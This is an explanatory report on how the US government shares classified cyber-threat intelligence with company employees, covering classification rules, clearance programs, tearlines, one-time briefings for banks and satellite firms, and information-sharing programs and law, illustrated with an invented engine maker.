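# Classified threat briefings to company employees and the secrecy they impose

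## Classified information, clearances and state-backed hackers

A classified threat briefing is a meeting or document in which a government gives company employees secret information about hackers who may target their company or have already entered its systems. To receive one, an employee normally needs a clearance, which is a government finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The employee also signs an agreement not to share the information with anyone the government has not approved to receive it. At most companies, this means the employee cannot tell nearly all of their colleagues, and often cannot tell the directors or investors.

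The hackers in these briefings mostly work for foreign governments, as members of an intelligence service or armed force or as contractors to one. They want designs, correspondence or access that would let them cut off power or water in a war, all of which require them to stay hidden. Criminal gangs, by contrast, want money, and many announce themselves with a ransom demand.

Several American agencies deal with such intrusions. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June 2026 policy under which the NSA's director is also national manager for the security of the government's most sensitive systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates break-ins inside the country and is often the agency that notifies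 the victim. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of essential services defend their networks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people and companies for clearances and inspects how contractors protect classified material. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center analyzes computer evidence and exchanges threat information with the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The NSA and these last two offices belong to the Defense Department. The department's head is now called the Secretary of War in documents such as the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

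### How an agency can know before the victim

On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI called the assistant general manager of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The bureau suspected that hackers were inside the utility's systems, and its agents arrived with CISA staff the following Monday. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, investigators traced the break-in back to February. They attributed it to Volt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government; China denies any involvement. The hackers were after operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help someone choose what to destroy. Dragos, the security firm the utility hired, withheld some details because law enforcement operations were continuing.

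Many victims learn of a break-in from outsiders. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Victims found the evidence themselves in 52% of them, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. The 34% includes warnings from security firms and business partners, so the government's share must be smaller, and companies that hire Mandiant may not be typical. Espionage also took longer to discover, with a median of 122 days from break-in to discovery, compared with 14 days across all cases.

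A government can discover a hack before the victim does because it may be monitoring the hackers' own network. The best public account of such an operation is de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which rests largely on anonymous American and Dutch sources. In the summer of 2014, hackers from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, broke into a network in a university building beside Red Square in Moscow that was used by Cozy Bear, a Russian group Western agencies had been hunting for years. The Dutch could follow the group's activity, and they also took over the security camera in the corridor outside to photograph everyone who entered and compare the faces with those of known Russian spies.

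That November the group got into the unclassified part of the US State Department's network. The Dutch told the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague, and over the next 24 hours they told American defenders where the group's control servers were, so the defenders could cut the intruders off from one after another. The defenders won, but the Russians had already used their access to trick a White House employee into giving up a password.

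American officials later told reporters that a "western ally" had been inside the Russian network. This angered the Dutch services, and de Volkskrant reported that they became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. They had also lost their access to Cozy Bear by the time the story appeared, but the newspaper did not blame the leak for that. Hackers often change their methods, and a new firewall can be enough to end this kind of access. The documented harm from the leak was therefore to trust between allies, but agencies most fear losing the access itself. In *Unveiling Public Safety* (2024), Pfaff, a researcher at the US intelligence agencies' own university, and Ripley, an intelligence official, warn that an adversary who sees released intelligence can sometimes trace its source, and then feed that source false information, or arrest or harm the person behind it.

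Watching the hackers does not guarantee a timely warning either. The NSA had been inside North Korean hackers' networks since 2010, according to a New York Times report relayed in CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015). Yet officials linked North Korea to the 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures only after it happened.

### What makes information classified

Classified information is anything a government has formally ruled must stay secret because its release would damage national security. In the United States, the rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and which is still in force. The detailed regulations under it, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), still cited it as their authority in July 2026, and critics of the system still described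 it as the governing order that September.

An official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. (A company's own records of an attack on its own computers do not ordinarily meet that test.) The information must also fall into one of eight categories, among them intelligence sources and methods, foreign government information, and the vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure that bear on national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do. The expected damage sets the level:

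| Level | Damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from a leak |
|---|---|
| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage" |
| Secret | "serious damage" |
| Confidential | "damage" |

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. The official doesn't have to write down the damage that disclosure could cause at the time of the decision, but must be able to justify the decision in writing if someone later challenges it.

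The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation have the power to make these decisions. Most classified documents, however, are created when someone copies or summarizes material that is already classified. This requires no special authority, but the person must carry the markings over to the new document. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The oversight office stopped publishing the counts because their quality was so poor.

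Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency." Under that wording, protecting the reputation of a hacked company or the FBI is not a lawful reason for secrecy.

Critics, including some inside the intelligence agencies, say that officials classify far too much. Pfaff and Ripley describe colleagues who classify material, even emails about lunch, "just to be on the safe side". Anyone with authorized access who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it, and the agency has 60 days to give a first written response. The information stays classified in the meantime, so the procedure is of little use to a company that needs to deal with an intruder in its network immediately. Classification usually expires automatically after ten years, though officials can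 set a term of up to 25 years, or longer to protect a human source.

### Who may see it

The White House order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, a finding called a clearance. The person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312. The person must also need that particular information for their work, a condition called need to know. A chief executive with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret reports, even those about their own company.

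Each clearance also covers information only up to a certain level. This limits who can receive threat warnings, because some intelligence agencies publish their finished reports only on Top Secret computer systems. Partners with Secret clearances cannot read these reports, as Pfaff and Ripley point out. Pfaff and Ripley would like a new category of classified information that agencies could release to trusted companies. Even a Top Secret clearance is not enough for some intelligence about sources and methods, which is held in compartments that each require a separate approval.

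The order's emergency exception lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, either to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information remains classified. Outside emergencies, agencies can give a company employee a one-time read-in, which is temporary permission to hear specified information without a standing clearance.

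### Indicators, attribution and tearlines

A threat report usually mixes facts that a company can use with facts that would expose the agency's source. Here is an invented one, about an imaginary maker of ship engines:

> TOP SECRET. Since March 3, hackers from Country A's military intelligence service have had access to the email server of Calloway Turbines. We can see one hacker's screen through software we placed on his computer. On March 9 he logged in with a Calloway engineer's password and copied the drawings of a naval engine. The group runs a program named updsvc.exe on the server and sends stolen files to the internet address 203.0.113.45. On March 11 the hacker's supervisor told him to break into two of Calloway's suppliers next.

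The program name and the internet address are indicators, technical traces of an intruder that a company can search for. Calloway's staff could look for both in an afternoon without knowing anything about Country A. Indicators become outdated quickly because hackers can rent a new address within minutes. They can also mislead. Some of the indicators that the US government linked to Russian hacking in a list published in December 2016 later turned out to be unrelated to it.

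Naming Country A's military intelligence service is attribution. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, described how analysts do this in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). They compare the traces of an operation with what they know of past incidents and of particular groups' habits and tools. They normally reach a series of judgments, each with its own level of confidence, about whether the incident was isolated, who probably did it, why, and whether a government ordered it. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence may not believe these judgments. After the Sony attack, private security companies doubted that North Korea was responsible, and CNN reported that officials stood by their conclusion, citing classified information that those companies could not see.

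To get a warning out without the source, an agency writes a tearline, the part of a classified report rewritten so that it can go out at a lower classification or with none. The tearline for the invented report might read:

> UNCLASSIFIED. State-backed hackers have had access to Calloway Turbines' email server since early March. The company should search for a program named updsvc.exe and for traffic to the internet address 203.0.113.45.

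Everything in the tearline is true and useful, but it does not mention Country A or the software on the hacker's computer. It leaves out the stolen drawings because only someone watching the theft would know which files the hacker took. It leaves out the order about the suppliers for the same reason, although the agency could send each supplier a separate tearline with something to search for.

ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* governs tearlines and still appears in *Intelligence Community Directives*, the office's current list. Intelligence reports that contain threat information should generally include a tearline, whose facts and judgments must be consistent with the original report. An agency that receives a request from another for a tearline must generally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must justify a refusal.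 Agencies may leave out several kinds of material, including anything that would identify a source, information from sensitive foreign partners, and foreign government information that came with restrictions. A tip like the Dutch one could fall under any of these. A tearline may also be classified at a lower level than the original report, in which case a reader without a clearance still cannot see it.

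The assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election that US agencies released in January 2017 shows what this kind of editing leaves out. The original was Top Secret, with extra restrictions for human sources and intercepted communications. ODNI said the public version's conclusions were identical to the original's, but the public version did not include the full supporting evidence, so readers had to decide how far they trusted the agencies.

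A company faces the same difficulty with less time and more money at stake, and the rules can prevent the employee best placed to act on a warning from explaining it. Suppose that Calloway's head of security holds the right clearance and has heard the full report. She knows that a foreign military took the naval drawings. She needs administrators to take the email server offline, a finance chief to pay for a new one, and a board that will accept a week of lost business. If none of them may hear the classified report, she can give them the tearline and urge them to hurry, but she cannot tell them what justifies the expense. The agency has its own reason to hold her to this, because if word reached Country A, the hacker would get a new computer and the NSA would no longer be able to follow the plan against the two suppliers.

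## How company employees are cleared and briefed

American agencies can clear or brief company employees in three ways. The National Industrial Security Program clears companies that do classified work for the government, and then their staff. Calloway's head of security can hold a clearance this way because her company builds engines for the navy under classified contracts. Banks and water utilities often have no such contracts, although foreign hackers target both. A Homeland Security program clears individual executives and specialists, mostly at companies that run essential services. An agency can also read someone in for a single briefing.

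### Clearances through a government contract

The industrial program clears companies to meet the government's needs. Under its rulebook, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a company can't apply for its own facility clearance, which is a finding that the company as a whole may have access to classified information. An agency that wants to hire the company, or a cleared contractor that wants its help, must sponsor it. The company must also need classified information to do the work or bid for it. Licenses, grants and research agreements can count as well as ordinary contracts, but a company that only wants better warnings about hackers can't get a clearance unless an agency decides that the government needs it to have them.

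One of five agencies then reviews the company. The Defense Department handles military work and delegates most of the job to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The company must operate in the United States under American law, have a record of honest dealing and employ enough cleared people to run a security program. The people in three positions must hold clearances: the senior manager, a facility security officer who supervises the protection of classified material, and an official who watches for insider threats (employees who might misuse their access). One person may hold the last two positions. The reviewing agency decides which other executives and directors need clearances.

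The Code of Federal Regulations requires a cleared company's senior manager to stay fully informed about its classified operations and to consider classified threat reporting when making decisions. The company should therefore have at least one person who can both hear a warning and order an expensive response to it, as long as the manager's clearance is high enough for the report.

Nobody at the company may see classified information until the agency grants the facility clearance. The agency can issue an interim clearance while its checks continue, or a limited one for a single, narrow purpose. It can also end the clearance when the company no longer needs access, so a company that finishes its last classified contract may lose its threat briefings.

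To keep secret documents, a company needs approval of its safes, rooms and procedures in addition to a facility clearance. Without that approval, employees have to read the material at an approved site, such as a government office.

Once the company has its clearance, it can request clearances for staff who need classified information to carry out the contract. It must keep these requests to a minimum and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" for later use. Each applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and gives fingerprints. The security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company. Government investigators search records and interview people where needed, and some agencies add a polygraph test. Officials then weigh the findings against national guidelines, a stage called adjudication. Approved applicants then sign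 the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness.

From then on, the company may itself share classified information, up to the level of its facility clearance, with any employee who meets the three conditions for access. Calloway's head of security could take a cleared network engineer into an approved room and explain what the hackers had done. Sharing compartmented intelligence would still require separate approval.

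### Numbers and delays

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had about 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting in mid-2026, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Continuous vetting uses automated record checks and has largely replaced reinvestigation every few years. The figure only roughly indicates how many contractor employees hold clearances, since the system can include people who have changed employers or left sensitive work.

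New applicants wait more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs published these figures, which the agency gave to an advisory committee of government and industry representatives:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Deciding whether to grant a clearance now takes longer than investigating the applicant. Officials can shorten the wait by granting a temporary clearance, normally for up to a year, if they have found nothing adverse so far.

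The published numbers make it hard to tell how much the delays have grown. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave totals of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last three months of 2025, but these covered only the fastest 90% of cases, while the newer averages cover all of them. Government-wide averages are a poor guide for companies because they include very many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out.

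The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body that oversees vetting, shows that the backlog of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. It attributes the rise to alerts from continuous vetting that investigators had to resolve, and to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. The fastest 90% of investigations nevertheless got faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that average times for new Top Secret clearances had lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, and that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every stage.

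Clearances help mainly when a company's employees already hold them, because even a well-run clearance process would be too slow for a company that has just learned of an intrusion.

### Foreign owners

Before granting a facility clearance, the reviewing agency asks whether a foreign person, company or government could use its influence over the company to gain access to classified information or disrupt classified work. The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The agency considers who owns the shares and can appoint directors, loans, foreign income, the company's record on exporting technology, and the foreign country's record of spying on the United States. A company with too much foreign influence cannot get a facility clearance until it adopts protections that satisfy the agency.

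The NISPOM matches the protection to the foreign owner's power. Suppose that a foreign shipbuilder bought part of Calloway:

- If the stake was too small to elect a director and carried no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. The board would certify each year that the shipbuilder had no unauthorized access to classified information.
- If the shipbuilder had a right to a seat but did not control the company, the agency could require a security control agreement. At least one cleared US citizen would then have to serve as an outside director.
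- If the shipbuilder controlled Calloway, the agency could require a special security agreement. The owner would keep a voice in the business but could not have a majority on the board. Before Calloway could see Top Secret or certain other highly sensitive information, the government would generally have to find that this was consistent with national security.

Foreign debt or revenue can complicate a company's clearance even when no shares change hands. The agency may ask the company to renegotiate a loan, pay off a problem debt or find more customers at home. A cleared company must also notify the agency when it starts negotiating its sale to a foreign buyer, and it will lose its clearance if it and the agency cannot agree on adequate protections.

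### Foreign employees

Only US citizens, including naturalized citizens, can get an ordinary clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible. Under the NISPOM, contractors must make every effort to keep foreign nationals out of jobs that may involve classified information.

The one narrow exception is a limited access authorization, which a foreign national can receive if they have rare skills urgently needed for a particular government contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret information, intelligence, information from other governments, or anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's country. A foreign engineer might therefore be able to work on a Secret component but could not use the authorization to hear an intelligence report about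 hackers trying to steal it.

This is a bigger obstacle for companies that recruit worldwide. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the research institute LawAI, noted that a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States are not citizens. It also said that the rules on past drug use may exclude or deter some experts who are citizens, especially in places like Silicon Valley. The report was about bringing outside experts into government during a crisis, but company employees who apply for clearances face the same obstacles.

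### Clearances for people who protect infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security has run a clearance program for private companies since 2006. It clears individuals, whose employers do not need a facility clearance. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) explains that the program is for people who neither work for a federal agency nor have a contract with one. An employee of a government contractor may also qualify if they have no part in the contract.

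The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set the present framework. It covers people who own, run or protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, along with experts who advise them. It also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security add others who need a clearance and cannot get one through the industrial program. The U.S. Code's *Title 6, §662* requires the department to open the application process to infrastructure owners and operators and to anyone else the Secretary selects. The department therefore has a lot of discretion over who can apply.

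The Department of Homeland Security clears few company employees. In 2022, CISA expected about 550 applicants a year, including state and local officials, down from an earlier estimate of 660. Under the department's *Classified National Security Information Program for State, Local, Tribal and Private Sector* (2012), a clearance is appropriate only when an unclassified version of the information would not be adequate. The recipient should be a leader, manager or executive who can make good use of the information. The directive also discourages agencies from clearing people in case they later need access, because the emergency exception is available.

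The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) describes how company employees get clearances. A federal official who works with the industry must nominate the employee, and the two complete a short form explaining why the employee needs a clearance. A senior official approves or rejects the form. The employee then fills in Standard Form 86 and gives fingerprints, as a contractor would. Investigators apply the same standards as for federal staff, and the department's security office decides whether to grant the clearance. The sponsoring agency is responsible for the funding.

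The clearance is normally at the Secret level, which shuts most holders out of reports on Top Secret systems, though agencies can make exceptions.

Employees with clearances also have trouble finding somewhere to read classified documents. A company can store these documents only if it has clearance under the industrial program, so most employees in the Homeland Security program must go to an authorized site, such as a state fusion center, where state and federal officials share information about threats. An agency may install a secure telephone at an uncleared company after checking the room and whether the company has foreign owners. The employee may not write down anything classified during a call, and the phone may not be connected to a fax machine or printer, because the notes or printouts would count as stored documents. Employees must therefore rely mostly on memory.

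Before receiving the clearance, the employee signs a statement that protecting classified information "takes precedence over corporate loyalty and influence." They must resist and report undue pressure to reveal it from any uncleared person, whatever that person's position. An uncleared chief executive who presses the head of security for details after a briefing could therefore be reported to the government.

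A later order, Executive Order 13691, supports a related program for sharing classified cybersecurity information with infrastructure companies. The Department of Homeland Security can approve a company to take part, and can also clear individuals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020), the department also takes on responsibilities similar to those of a facility security officer, which spares the company some work.

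### One-time read-ins

Agencies can also bypass both programs. The NISPOM leaves them free to give classified information they control to anyone they designate, subject to the general rules on secrecy. They have used this freedom to brief uncleared executives in groups.

One such briefing followed a long series of attacks in 2012 and 2013 that used infected computers to disrupt the online banking sites of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and other American banks. In April 2013 the FBI gave one-day clearances to scores of bank executives, including security officers, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2013). The executives went to FBI field offices and joined a classified video conference about "who was behind the keyboards," as the FBI's Richard McFeely put it.

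Reuters reported that more than 40 field offices took part. McFeely (2013), in *Cybersecurity*, described the event to a Senate committee that June and mentioned executives from more than 40 banks. Both figures may be right. He also said that the FBI had organized the briefing with the Treasury Department and was by then giving companies classified briefings almost daily.

McFeely told Reuters that the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping victims informed about its investigations. Some victims were reluctant to work with the authorities because they feared attention from investors and the press. The one-day clearances were part of an attempt to persuade them to cooperate. McFeely would not say what the banks had been told, or even whether Iran was responsible, although US intelligence officials had already blamed Iran for the attacks.

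The government shared the technical evidence much more widely. Between October 2012 and June 2013, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sent more than 130 countries nearly 168,000 internet addresses of computers that the agencies believed the attackers could use. Foreign authorities could clean up these machines without learning who had directed the attacks. The classified briefing therefore seems to have been valuable mainly for identifying the attackers, which may have helped executives judge how long the attacks would last and how much to spend on defense. Neither McFeely nor Reuters described anything a bank did differently after the briefing.

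The satellite industry got a similar briefing in 2022. Russian military hackers had knocked out much of the KA-SAT network, owned by the American company Viasat, at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February. Intelligence officials feared for other satellite operators, and by mid-May they had held a classified briefing for executives, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite. Executives without clearances got temporary permission to attend. Stacey Dixon, the second-ranking official at ODNI, led the effort, and the FBI and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center were among the agencies that gave the briefing. The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group that circulates warnings among its members, helped arrange it. Its director, Erin Miller, said that a "significant number" of members had received what officials called "one time read-ons."

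Kevin Coggins, a board member of the group, called the decision "unprecedented," although the FBI had done much the same for the banks nine years earlier. As he pointed out, though, it differed from the industrial program in an important way: officials had accepted that operating in space gave companies a need to know about the threats, even if they had no government contracts.

Miller later told the magazine that the briefing had followed a surge of attacks on space systems that year. She declined to give specifics because doing so would be "crossing the line." Other operators who might have been targets could not learn from her about the attacks that were still secret.

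Niv David, a cybersecurity director at the telecommunications company Ericsson, objected from the audience at a conference where Miller and Coggins spoke. "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," he said. The Viasat attack supported his objection, because researchers at the security firm Sentinel Labs had found that the malware used against Viasat's terminals could attack many other kinds of equipment. Many potential victims were therefore outside the briefing for satellite executives, and they needed the malware's technical traces more than the secret intelligence. Coggins accepted part of the criticism, comparing the situation to a neighborhood watch whose best-informed members can advise people to put a lock on the door but can't tell them why.

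### How the routes compare

| | Industrial program | Homeland Security program | One-time read-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 197 days on average for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, after the company finds a sponsor | A nomination, then the same kind of investigation as for federal staff | One day, once an agency decides to hold a briefing |
| Reach | About 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting | About 550 applicants a year, including state and local officials | Scores of people in the bank case |
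| Cost to the company | Security staff, cleared managers, secure premises and sometimes changes to its ownership or finances | Mostly the employee's time | The employee's time and travel |
| Afterwards, the employee may | Attend more briefings, talk to cleared colleagues who need to know, and keep documents if the company has approval | Attend more briefings, usually up to Secret, and perhaps use a secure phone | Act on what they remember without revealing it |

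Reading in an executive may take only a day, but the company can wait months for the invitation. The banks had endured attacks for most of a year before the FBI invited them in, while the satellite companies waited less than three months. A company that requests a read-in has no assurance of getting one, and it may not know there is anything to ask about.

A read-in also ends when the briefing does. If the hackers change their methods a week later, the agency must arrange new permission before it can tell the employee anything else classified, but it can brief an employee with a standing clearance as often as it likes. In a long intrusion like the one at the Littleton utility, being able to repeat briefings could matter more than holding the first one quickly.

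The industrial program is the only one of the three that makes it reasonably easy for a company to build a cleared team and work with classified documents on its own premises, but it is also the hardest to join without a government contract. Robert Knake, a cybersecurity specialist, wanted to give infrastructure companies some of the same advantages. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Cyber Brief*, he proposed clearing more of their staff and buildings, and using different standards from those for defense contractors to decide who could hold clearances. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to start collecting information on threats to these companies specifically. Without that, a company could clear its staff and find that the agencies had little to tell them.

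## Programs that pass classified intelligence to industry, and their results

A clearance lets an employee legally receive classified intelligence, but separate programs deliver it. Some programs brief a person, who then decides what the company should do. Others load indicators into equipment that automatically blocks matching traffic.

Suppose that Calloway Turbines, the invented engine maker, gets both. Its head of security learns from a briefing that a foreign military wants the naval drawings and is using an engineer's password. She can move people from guarding the payroll system to guarding the design files, ask for a larger budget, and have her team check the engineers' accounts first. The indicator in the same report, the internet address 203.0.113.45, goes into a firewall, which drops all traffic to that address. The block takes seconds and needs nobody's agreement, but it stops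 working once the hackers rent another address. The briefing stays useful for longer because the hackers will still want the drawings.

### The Defense Department's program for contractors

The Defense Department's voluntary cybersecurity program for contractors began in 2007, with classified briefings to the heads of defense companies. The department made it permanent in 2013. According to *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, 2016), the program protects defense information on contractors' unclassified networks. Contractors keep classified designs on separate systems, but much unclassified information about the same weapons passes through their ordinary email and file servers.

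The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center runs the exchange. A contractor that finds a suspicious program can send it to the center, whose analysts take it apart and advise on how to remove it. The center also sends indicators and other threat information, some of it classified, to members in close to real time. Each company's staff then decide what to search for and what to block.

Contractors must report some incidents to the center (DC3) whether or not they have joined the program. DC3 makes those reports available to government readers on a Secret-level network within two hours of receiving them. It shares details that would identify the company only with certain groups, such as officials who are investigating the incident or are responsible for work it affects.

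Classified indicators are harder to use than unclassified ones. A member with cleared staff can read them on the program's classified network, DIBNet, but entering a secret internet address into an ordinary firewall would put classified information on an unclassified system, which the storage rules forbid. Calloway's head of security might know which address the hackers were using and still have to wait for a tearline before she could block it.

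Until 2024, only contractors with facility clearances could join. The department then opened the program to other contractors that handle its sensitive unclassified information, though companies without a facility clearance still can't receive the classified reports. The NSA puts the defense industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, so the change made many more eligible for the unclassified reports.

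DIBNet's real value turned out to be collaboration among its members, according to an article on the Council on Foreign Relations website by Robert Knake, who has argued for giving security clearances to more infrastructure staff. Its creators had expected the value to come from the classified information. Knake's view is one informed observer's judgment, but it is plausible. Contractors that build parts of the same aircraft often face the same hackers, and a security officer who finds new malware can describe it to counterparts at other companies without waiting for an intelligence agency's approval.

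### The NSA's services for contractors

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers contractors help that doesn't require them to handle secrets. The main example is a filter for the domain name system, which computers use to turn a website's name into an internet address. When an employee clicks a link in a malicious email, the filter withholds the site's address if it lists the site as malicious or suspicious, so the computer never connects. DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* states that the service draws on the NSA's "unique insights" and can stop malware and deceptive emails from foreign governments.

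A company can use the filter without knowing how the NSA came to suspect a site. Its staff see only that a request failed. If requests from one computer keep failing, they can investigate it, since it may already be infected.

The NSA also arranges scans of contractors' internet-connected equipment. Each company gets a list of weaknesses to fix, ranked by severity and by whether hackers are already exploiting them. Another service uses AI to test a company's internal network by trying to break in. These services rely mostly on commercial tools and ordinary testing, so they could find a security weakness at Calloway even if the NSA had never heard of Country A's hackers.

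The agency's Enduring Security Framework brings officials together with technology, communications and defense companies to study weaknesses in systems that many companies use, and it publishes unclassified guidance. If a manufacturer hears about a weakness and fixes its product, customers benefit when they install the update, without attending a briefing. This works only for weaknesses that a manufacturer can fix, so it would not help Calloway with a stolen password.

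### Blocking attacks for customers who never see the indicators

Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a Homeland Security program, was designed to let companies benefit from classified indicators without getting security clearances for their staff. It grew out of a 2011 pilot with defense contractors. In February 2013 a presidential order extended it to all 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, and Homeland Security later allowed any organization based in the United States to buy the service.

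As ODNI and the three departments described it in 2016, the program worked in four steps:

1. Homeland Security obtained sensitive and classified threat information from agencies across the government.
2. It turned this into indicators and passed them to approved commercial service providers.
3. The providers used the indicators to protect their customers' traffic.
4. If a customer agreed, the provider could send Homeland Security limited, anonymous information about what it had detected.

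The provider needed to be able to protect classified information, but the customer did not. Under the program, the government did not monitor private networks or directly receive the customers' threat detections.

This would solve Calloway's problem of having a secret address that nobody may enter into a firewall. The service provider could block the connection from its own secure equipment, which would cut off the hackers' route for sending out files. No one at Calloway would have to keep anything secret from the finance chief or the board.

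Calloway would also learn very little under this arrangement. Its staff couldn't search last month's records for an address they had never seen, so they might not discover that the hackers had already used it to remove the engine drawings. The malicious program would still be on the email server and could contact a different address. If the provider blocked a legitimate supplier because of a faulty indicator, Calloway couldn't examine the evidence.

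Blocking can also endanger the source, even when nobody at the companies knows the secret. If traffic to a new control server fails at several companies within an hour, the hackers may work out that someone has identified the server. An agency therefore has to decide whether protecting those companies is worth the risk of losing its ability to track the group.

### What the 2015 Act requires

Section 103 of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of defense and homeland security to issue procedures for sharing:

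- classified indicators and defensive measures with people who have suitable clearances;
- threat information that agencies can declassify;
- unclassified indicators and defensive measures, with the public if appropriate;
- information about threats to particular organizations, so they can prevent or limit the damage;
- regular advice on good security practice, with attention to the difficulties of small businesses.

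The officials issued the procedures in February 2016. They mostly describe programs agencies were already running and do not commit anyone to spending more. They encourage agencies to share as broadly and quickly as possible but leave the rules on sources and methods in place. The agency that produced a classified report keeps control over its release.

A warning may have to pass through two agencies before it reaches a company. Homeland Security's operations center received classified indicators from other parts of the government. If its staff thought more companies needed an indicator, they had to ask the agency that produced it for permission to lower its classification or remove the sensitive parts. The center also gave agencies a standing list of the information it most wanted, so they could anticipate some of these requests.

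Companies could work more closely with the center by joining its Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program. Members signed a research agreement with the department, which could give their staff access to the center's watch floor and make them eligible for clearances.

For companies already under attack, the procedures refer to the FBI's one-time read-ins. These can cover technical indicators that could help technicians find the intruder and stop a continuing threat. Agents often add a briefing on how serious the threat is, to persuade the company that the search is urgent.

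| Channel | What the company receives | Who changes the network |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contractor program | Reports and indicators, classified for members with clearances | The company's staff |
| NSA domain name filter | Protection from suspicious sites | The filter, automatically |
| Enduring Security Framework | Discussions for participants and public guidance for everyone | Manufacturers and their customers |
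| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | Protection based on classified indicators that it can't see | The service provider |
| FBI briefing for victims | Specified secrets and indicators, under a temporary clearance | The company's staff |

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11. A short-term spending package had extended it to that date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026). By late November, Congress had already let the Act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

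Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to keep the Act's liability protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). These protections make companies less likely to be sued for sharing threat information. Business groups hope to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

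A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Another lapse would probably do more to discourage companies from reporting to the government than to stop agencies from briefing companies. The Defense Department's program, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services and the FBI's briefings all rest on other authority, and the first two are older than the Act. But an agency that stops hearing what companies have found will have less to compare with its own intelligence, and fewer warnings to send to the next victim.

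### Industry staff inside Britain's cyber agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, takes staff from industry on part-time placements through a scheme called Industry 100. They remain employees of their companies while they work with the center's specialists.

This could help with a problem that American programs have to solve from a distance. The analyst who writes a tearline may not know which details a power company can use. A power company engineer working beside the analyst can explain that the model of a damaged controller matters more than the name of the hacking group, and the analyst can then try to get it released. Before sending out a warning, the British center can also learn how companies make decisions.

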